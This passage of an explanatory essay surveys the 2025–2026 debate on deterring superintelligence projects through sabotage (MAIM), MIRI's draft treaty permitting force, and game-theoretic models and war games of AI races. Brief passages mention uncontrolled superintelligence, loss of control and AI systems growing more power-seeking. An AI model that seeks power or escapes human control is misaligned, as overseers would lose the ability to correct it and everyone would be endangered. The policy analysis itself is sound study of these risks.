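However, a developer that blames its failures on bad luck won't take such attacks as a warning. For MAIM to work, the developer's government has to know that rivals are able and willing to interfere, even if it can't tell which failures they caused. Threats against other assets avoid this problem, and a state could make them even if it couldn't reach the rival's data centres. But they extend the dispute well beyond AI, and the rival can respond with similar threats.

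### Why burial would not help much

A state could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the machines and adding many more chips later would be difficult. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

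Neither estimate comes with a calculation, but construction time is the more convincing obstacle. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten, and a state in a race could hardly wait that long. The cost is less of an obstacle for a superpower. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt site would cost $220 billion even above ground, but the largest technology companies spent nearly twice that on capital projects in 2025.

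Iran's experience supports part of the argument. It built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain at Fordow, and the United States still bombed the plant in June 2025. But Israel had no bombs heavy enough to do this on its own. Burying a site may therefore reduce the number of countries that can strike it, even if it can't protect the site from the strongest. This would weaken MAIM somewhat, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to be at risk from any rival that finds it unacceptable.

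### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would need some effort to remain stable. They want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. Even a rumour of fortification might make rivals think they had to act soon. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, since a country that could block retaliation might dare to strike first.

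*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that each state make its escalation ladder clear, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It calls on states to stop chip smuggling, because the arrangement it proposes assumes that only governments which weigh the consequences can build dangerous AI. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack kills fewer people. However, leaders may be more willing to order a strike if it would kill few civilians.

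The remaining measures concern transparency. A state that threatens sabotage can use the threat to demand inspections, which would help it distinguish data centres used to pursue superintelligence from those that only serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually carry out these inspections, reading a developer's code on site and reporting only whether the developer was keeping to agreed limits, so that no human inspector would see the developer's secrets. They call this idea speculative. They also mention joint off-switches that would let several states together stop a project.

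MAIM also requires developers to have limited security. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, recommending protection against well-financed terrorist groups but rejecting the stricter goal of keeping out the most capable states. The reported security of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 was close to this level. If the companies improve it as much as their critics want, quieter forms of sabotage may become harder, and rivals may have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles.

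The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that it would give states time to become richer and more cooperative, and that states could then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The comparison holds in several respects. Under either arrangement, the two sides are vulnerable and cannot quickly change this, and each has to know that the other is able and willing to act. Both arrangements also depend on leaders who care about the consequences. In both, a new defence can be dangerous because it may tempt its owner to take more risks, or a rival to strike before the defence is ready.

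Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it mainly threatens to prevent a rival's project from succeeding, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the MAIM threat inconsistently, as "preventive sabotage" in their abstract and as a "retaliatory response" in their conclusion.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which is still possible after an attack if some of a state's weapons survive, sabotage is useless once a rival has a working superintelligence. The saboteur therefore has to find the project and judge its progress in time. An ordinary commercial training run might also look much the same from outside as a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else.

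A country carrying out its threat would also have more to lose under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost much of what it wanted to protect, but one that bombs a data centre in peacetime could still lose all of it, including through nuclear retaliation, because MAIM would exist alongside nuclear deterrence. Threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are therefore much more credible than those on the higher rungs, especially as a failed training run is a small loss compared with a destroyed city. States could sabotage each other several times and learn how the other side responds.

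The attacks on nuclear programmes are therefore a closer precedent than the nuclear standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as a sign of what leaders may consider when a rival is about to gain power. But the United States let China test its bomb, so a government can fear a rival's project and still decide that an attack would be worse.

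### Force under a treaty

MAIM leaves each state to judge which foreign projects are too dangerous. A treaty could define this in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from November 2023, would postpone human-level AI until the international community is confident that it can control such AI. Barnett and Scher also prefer an agreement. They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage and low under a coordinated halt, though they think relying on threats might lead to such a halt. The low rating seems optimistic, because members would enforce the halt with airstrikes.

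MIRI has drafted an agreement that sets out when members could use force. The draft first appeared online as a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI calls the draft preliminary and admits that its writers are not policy experts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text with a commentary in November, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

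The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations, so a developer could not easily break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

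Scher and colleagues want to enforce these limits worldwide because a smaller agreement would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might need only a couple of years to catch up.

A member that suspects another of a violation would first use a dispute procedure. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council ordered an inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough to persuade members to wait for a ruling before they attack.

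Article XII sets the conditions for an attack, which the draft calls a Protective Action. A member needs credible evidence that someone is breaking, or is about to break, the agreement's limits in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The target may be a member, a country that never joined or a private group. The action has to be necessary and proportionate. It should also be a last resort, so except in an emergency the member has to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project through computer networks, seize the chips or destroy hardware by military force.

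The attacker must publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets and when it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. It must limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The attack must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, the owner verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

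The draft weakens its requirement for evidence by presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A company that secretly used half as many could expose its country to an attack, although R1 is nowhere near superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. They also note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a fixed limit becomes less safe over time.

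A member also doesn't need permission to attack. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. A country that never joined would have accepted none of this, so members that attacked it would be relying on a claim of self-defence.

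No member would have to take part in an attack. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but must help, or at least not obstruct, those who take reasonable measures to enforce it. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, calls the arrangement a "defensive military coalition".

Most arms-control agreements leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement should state them because it depends on deterrence, and because written conditions make the right to attack harder to abuse. They cite as precedents Stuxnet, the bombing of Iran in June 2025, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it had obstructed weapons inspectors. But they caution that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it would work. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued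 its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that a treaty would be ineffective without verification, and that states would break it if they faced no threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty provides for both verification and the threat of force. The treaty would be easiest to enforce against a small country with few chips. If the United States or China cheated, enforcement would require the other to attack a nuclear power, and the cheating country would have to keep its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

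## Would the threat of sabotage deter? Objections and replies, 2025 and 2026

MAIM can deter a state only if that state expects rivals to notice its bid for superintelligence in time, dare to attack and do enough damage to make the bid pointless. Within weeks of the proposal, critics questioned whether these conditions would be met. In April 2025 the policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points, such as whether a state can see the danger coming and whether its response is sure to work. They found MAIM weaker or doubtful on all seven.

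In September 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than on retaliation. This answers some of the seven points, but several objections don't depend on the nuclear comparison.

### Could a rival see it coming?

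Satellites can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) worries that governments will concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres, and miss better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its success had surprised them.

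Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, and sabotage what is actually a national cloud service. Or they might overlook a new model design and do nothing until China had won. A government that thinks losing would be fatal will be more afraid of waiting too long than of attacking by mistake, so it may act on weak evidence. Its rival can foresee this and may decide to attack first.

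MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers themselves often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. Further training and better tools can also make a finished model considerably more capable. A foreign intelligence agency has to judge all this from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state threatens to attack if its rival crosses a line but may need the inspections to find out whether the rival has crossed it.

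Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that intelligence agencies will spy on AI companies whatever anyone thinks about deterrence, and that security at most companies is lax enough to let them. They also say that most projections put months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

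A rival would probably notice a large project. DeepSeek's R1 surprised people because it was cheap, but it roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released. A company trying to get far ahead would need huge numbers of chips for months, and a capable intelligence service would have a good chance of hearing about it. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, his December 2025 review of the debate, that the speed of AI self-improvement may suit deterrence. If it took days, rivals would notice too late, and if it took many years, nobody would get far enough ahead to threaten them. At speeds in between, rivals would have a reason to act and enough time to do so.

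Interpreting the evidence is harder. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government could therefore know exactly what an American company was doing and still not see it as a threat.

The risk of false alarms is also a bigger problem for MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja admit. If a developer expects rivals to attack no matter what it does, it has no reason to hold back. Every race has this problem, but it matters more for MAIM because MAIM relies on states attacking dangerous projects and leaving the others alone.

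### What would trigger an attack?

If AI systems did half of the research at an American company in January, 55% in February and 60% in March, China would struggle to name the month in which ordinary business became a bid for dominance. The company could also keep any single step from looking worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. MIRI points out that normal product development makes the problem worse, because a model that gets better at programming for customers probably also gets better at AI research.

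Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Once the automated researchers are running, their owner may be very close to a weapon that could, for example, disable a nuclear arsenal. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that the last stage might take only days or weeks.

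Hendrycks and Khoja defend their red line but deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney mentions Russian aircraft near NATO countries. NATO hasn't announced exactly when it would shoot one down, but the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail to make the limits clear, a state can use a minor attack to show that its rival has gone too far.

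Neither example is much like AI development. A pilot knows when he is approaching a border, and a hacker knows when he is attacking a power station. A company that hands a little more of its research to AI every month is doing the same as its competitors, and even it may not know when it has gone too far. The power grid is also weak evidence for deterrence, because few states would want to black out the United States in peacetime even if it had no nuclear weapons.

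Still, a vague threat can deter an extreme act. A government would know if it had put thousands of AI systems in charge of designing their successors. So MAIM might deter a state from taking that final step, but it would do much less to prevent the gradual automation that comes before it. If the state took the step anyway, its rivals might have little time to attack.

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which other countries could monitor more easily. But MIRI admits that an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a government would find it much harder to justify bombing an ordinary data centre than a project that was openly building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think better transparency could let states agree on earlier lines. Without it, states relying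 on MAIM have to choose between an early line that forbids a lot of harmless work and a later one that outsiders can barely detect.

### How much time would an attack buy?

Successful sabotage can achieve very little, because a developer can return to a saved copy of its model. MIRI adds that AI chips come in different types and belong to different companies, so malware written to break them would probably miss many, and operators could protect others just by switching off the power. MIRI's critique also draws on two tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never halted AI development, though MIRI says the sample is limited.

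The other developers are a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose the leading company is two years away from building a dangerous system and the next company is four months behind it. That gap is plausible, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the best models by about four months. If a foreign state stops the leader for a year, or even permanently, the second company still builds the system in two years and four months, so the attack delays the system by only four months.

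What the attacker has gained depends on who it is:

- If the attacker is the country of the second company, it has turned a four-month deficit into an eight-month lead. That is a big improvement, but it now has the most advanced project and is the obvious target for the next attack.
- If China is the attacker and the second company is also American, China has gained four months and made an enemy of the United States.
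- If the attacker was afraid that the leader would lose control of its AI, it has gained four months for safety research. But it has also put another company in front, and that company may be less careful.

Disrupting the shared supply of chips would slow every developer at once. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". But developers would still have the chips they already owned and could keep improving their software.

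This example assumes that developers normally triple their computing power every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year, which is equivalent to another tripling. Together these make a ninefold improvement each year. Without new chips, software alone gives a threefold improvement, which developers would normally achieve in six months (because three times three is nine). A one-year blockage therefore delays everyone by about six months.

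| What the attacker stops | Delay before anyone builds the dangerous system |
|---|---|
| The leader, for one year | 4 months |
| The leader, for two years | 4 months |
| The leader and the second company, for one year | 8 months |
| All new chips, for one year | 6 months |
| All new chips, for two years | 12 months |

These numbers depend on the assumptions behind them. Followers learn a lot from the leader, so the second company might slow down once it had nobody to copy, which would make the delay longer than four months. But it might also speed up by hiring the leader's engineers.

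For chips, timing matters most. If the leader were only two months from the dangerous system, it would already have most of the chips it needed, and a blockage would delay it by about two months at best. An attack on chip supplies therefore has to come early, when there is the least evidence that anyone is doing something dangerous, so it fits MIRI's idea of an early line much better than MAIM's late red line.

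Blocking chip supplies would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI, and it might hurt the attacker too. American companies own most of the AI chips already in use, so if China cut off the supply of new ones, it could preserve the American lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any of this could work permanently. Algorithms and chips keep improving, and developers are getting better at spreading training across many sites. At some point a dangerous project may not need a large data centre, which would leave no obvious place to attack. They conclude that deterrence can slow AI down but probably can't halt it.

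Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that sabotage will gain some years. They add that it also has indirect effects, since a state that expects sabotage has to spend money and time protecting its project, and a state that fortifies everything and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions.

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that the threat of a few months' delay, or even of losing a project, might not deter a determined state. If a rival destroys the project, the state loses essentially what it would have lost by giving the project up, so it may as well try.

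A simple calculation shows when they are right. Suppose a government values success at 100 and the resources a project needs at 10, in the same units. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the expected gain from going ahead is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the project is still worth trying. The expected gain is negative only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. But if the government also expects to lose another 20 from wider attacks whenever sabotage works, the expected gain at the 80% rate falls to 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, and the government should give up.

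MIRI reaches a similar view without the numbers. It thinks sabotaging the project alone probably can't deter a state that expects to gain world dominance, so rivals would also have to threaten things outside AI. MIRI accepts that leaders are often more cautious than this kind of calculation implies, and that some might give up a project because they couldn't face losing so much money. The critics have the stronger case, at least against attacks on one company at a time.

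Extra time also might not make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would help researchers trying to make AI controllable, but they worry that states in a standoff would train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

### Would the victim retaliate elsewhere?

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project may itself face threats of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could push them towards that choice by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously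 riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better security left missiles as the only way to stop a project, a state might start a nuclear crisis by firing on a data centre where it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced model. This could happen even if most countries could still use cyberattacks, because one frightened state that had missiles but lacked skilled hackers would be enough.

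In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that missiles would be much use. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest if the attacker wants to stop a whole country's AI development. Stopping one company would take fewer missiles, but in the example above it would gain the attacker only four months.

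Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for superintelligence is itself the act of aggression, so sabotage is a form of self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes. They also think the alternative is worse, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give both sides a chance to stop before war.

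Their own comparison, with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, isn't very reassuring. Iran had no nuclear weapons but still hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf in 2026, and China could do far more damage.

Their argument works better for minor sabotage, which is unlikely to start a war. But a government would be most afraid to carry out the attacks that would cause a long delay.

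Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work roughly as predicted.

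On the same figures, the chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down is about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, and he says others disagree with many of the details. But he is fairly sympathetic to the argument, and even he thinks MAIM will probably not work this way and that there is a substantial chance of a dangerous confrontation.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

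Mazarr thinks the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which is the opposite of what MAIM recommends. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant AI would need time to turn its ideas into tested discoveries and manufactured goods. If he is right, no country will suddenly gain the ability to disarm another, so there will be no good moment for a preventive attack.

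He is more worried about several separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, hackers using it to attack power or water supplies, or AI systems causing harm by themselves. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the promise not to attack, it includes some openness about AI policy and cooperation against dangers that both countries fear. The United States would also try to learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes and keep investing in its own AI so that it never fell far behind. The most important part is resilience, which would involve dispersing, hiding and fortifying US AI infrastructure and preparing the rest of society to keep working through disruption.

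He bases this on his reading of the Cold War. He thinks nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the normal way to keep the peace.

Other RAND researchers have similar ideas. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In July 2026 RAND also suggested that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it managed the risks better. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second.

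Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why reassurance might matter so much. They think people who favour racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers of the race, and so usually assume that a country does best by racing whatever its rival does. In their revised, illustrative scoring, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, but a country that isn't sure still has a reason to race, because it would get 1 instead of 0 if the rival raced too. A promise to hold back therefore has to be believable to change the rival's decision.

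That is where Mazarr's plan looks weakest. An earlier essay by Hendrycks and Khoja contains much of a reply. They say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Mazarr himself admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Delaney mentions that the United States could strengthen them by giving its AI models a rule that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a model without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept this restriction, and China would also need a way to check that it had done so.

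Hendrycks and Khoja would also dispute the forecast of gradual progress. If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a four-month lead, which hardly matters now, would equal 40 months of progress at today's speed and could become decisive.

Resilience has problems too. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, both countries would know less than they do now. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would lead to panic. Mazarr could reply that a country confident of surviving an attack needs less information about its rival. That may be true of an attack by another state, but fortified data centres and emergency plans wouldn't help much against an uncontrolled superintelligence trying to kill everyone.

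The choice between the two plans depends mainly on how fast AI will improve once it can do its own research, which nobody knows yet. Governments currently behave more as Mazarr expects. He says neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think a decisive moment is close, though he accepts that this could change.

Some measures make sense under either plan. Delaney recommends research on verifying agreements and on keeping AI under human control, whatever one thinks of MAIM. The plans conflict mainly over security, because MAIM needs data centres to stay vulnerable to foreign states and Mazarr wants to protect them. Companies also have their own reasons to keep thieves out, so that vulnerability could disappear even if no government decides to abandon MAIM.

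## How likely is a preventive attack? Studies, models and war games, 2025 and 2026

A government might still attack a rival's AI programme if the threat of an attack had failed to deter the rival. No state is yet known to have attacked an AI programme to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, so researchers cannot estimate the likelihood from past cases. They have relied instead on theories of why wars start, mathematical models and simulated crises.

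### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. They set out the variables that shape this risk, work through three scenarios, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

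The usual explanation of preventive war comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who described it in 1995 as a commitment problem. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, because it wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore fight now, even though both would be better off with a deal they could trust.

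A government that reasons this way has to believe that AGI will give its rival a large, fast and lasting gain in power. Speed and duration matter because a state can adapt to a slow change and wait out a brief one. The government also has to expect the rival to use the new power against it, and to think that an attack would work and would leave it better off than living with a stronger rival.

Leaders can't be sure of any of this. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival will soon build AGI, a 30% chance that AGI would be decisive, a 50% chance that the rival would use it to dominate others, and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent all this. Multiplying these invented figures gives an attack about a 2% chance of averting domination, and few governments would start a war with a nuclear power for that. If the government gave each a 90% chance, the attack's chance of averting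 domination would be 66%. The risk of war could therefore rise sharply if leaders changed their minds about AGI, even without any change in AI itself.

In his newsletter, Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. He answered the question of whether AI makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a trap for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI may become, leaders can prepare for it, but some may also conclude that they have to attack.

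Leaders can also be wrong about another state's programmes. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that inspectors later found no longer existed. Evidence about an AI programme would probably be even harder to interpret.

The finding about monopolies is plausible. A state that has AGI knows it works and how valuable it is, and may have new weapons that make an attack seem low-risk, whereas a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over a technology that might prove less useful than expected. The Israeli and American strikes on nuclear programmes fit this pattern, because both attackers had nuclear weapons and their targets did not. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, although some Americans argued for it.

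Delaney's guesses about MAIM seem much more pessimistic, implying a 42% chance that China would respond to an American lead in superintelligence with an attack that delayed American AI by at least six months. However, he counts any attack with that effect, including a cyber operation that kills nobody, while Burdette and Demelash ask about war. A government could easily be willing to sabotage a rival but not to bomb it.

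### Why the size of the disaster might not matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. In this model, neither state can attack the other's programme, but Tan compares their choice with a nuclear first strike.

Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike that costs I to carry out. With probability p, the strike destroys the rival's arsenal and the attacker wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the rival retaliates and the attacker loses D. The expected gain is pV − (1 − p)D − I. If the state waits, deterrence holds and it gains or loses nothing. So the strike pays only if the prize is larger than

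V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

Suppose, for illustration, that I = 1 and D = 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, V* is (1 + 10)/0.9, or about 12. If it has a 50% chance, V* is (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. A state with a less reliable strike therefore needs a far bigger prize to justify attacking. Worse retaliation also raises the threshold, as in ordinary nuclear deterrence.

For AGI, Tan reinterprets p as the chance that the system stays under control and D as the loss if it doesn't. Both states suffer that loss, whichever deployed the system. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − p)D. The loss term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when they are compared, and deploying first is better whenever V is larger than I/p.

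| Chance of success (p) | Loss from disaster (D) | Smallest prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Smallest prize that makes deploying AGI better than letting the rival do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | about 12 | about 1.1 |
| 90% | 200 | about 23 | about 1.1 |
| 50% | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 50% | 200 | 202 | 2 |

Tan calls the gap between the last two columns the "suicide region". The nuclear threshold is also the prize at which deploying AGI has a positive expected value once a state counts the risk of disaster. In the third row, for example, a state would deploy AGI for a prize of 50 even though it expected to lose by doing so, because it would expect to lose more if its rival deployed first. A worse disaster widens the gap but doesn't move the lower threshold.

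The race gets worse if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of staying under control and its rival's only 80%. With D = 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, which is more than the cost of 1, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the governments most afraid of AGI may race the hardest.

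His remedies include making developers liable for unsafe deployment and giving the loser a share of the prize. By his formulas, with D = 100, the loser would need about 48% of the prize to close the suicide region if control is 90% likely, and nearly 50% if control is 50% likely.

The disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy AGI if you don't. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let both states pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing removes it. They vary how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be.

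In a simplified version, two equally capable states value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and catastrophe at −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it always finishes first but has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is therefore better for both if C exceeds about 2.3, and anyone who takes human extinction seriously would accept a value that high.

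But that holds only if each state trusts the other to pause. If a state knows its rival will race, it expects −0.15C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing, so C cancels out, as Tan says. In their full model, Roussel and colleagues find that a high enough C can make a state pause even against a rival that races. They also find a less stable case in which the leader pauses out of caution and the country behind it uses the pause to catch up.

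Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but these are weak evidence of governments' views. President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), is close to Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything.

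Neither model includes attacks. If Tan's states could attack each other, the size of the disaster would affect their choices again. In the example with p = 0.5 and D = 100, a state that lets its rival deploy AGI expects to lose 50. It should therefore be willing to accept losses of up to 50 from an attack that is sure to prevent the deployment, and up to 100 if the disaster is twice as bad. So even if a shared danger doesn't restrain developers, it could still give states a reason to attack them, unless the attack risked a nuclear war that was just as bad.

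*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, first models sabotage between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. The incentives get worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

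They also get worse when the two countries play repeatedly, although repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other's cheating in the next round. The threat of punishment may be weaker here because the winner of one round could be too powerful to punish in the next. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others.

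These models show which beliefs matter, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because each author chose the payoffs. If the real payoffs matched those in Root's simplest game, the United States and China should already be sabotaging each other's AI programmes. They may be doing so in secret, but it is at least as likely that neither government yet thinks the stakes are that high.

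### War games and the proposal to plan for strikes on China

In war games, players act as leaders who must decide quickly with poor information. In MIRI's two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players often chose sabotage. Players may be bolder than real leaders because nobody dies if they make a mistake, and the designers decide what options they have. Researchers can therefore use games to identify ways a crisis might unfold, but not to estimate how likely each one is. In October 2025, experts on China and crisis simulation discussed such scenarios at the Hoover Institution in Washington, including some in which AI made conflict between the two countries less likely.

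Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama White House, proposed that the American government run an exercise of this kind. Officials would work out what might lead Washington to act against a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026.

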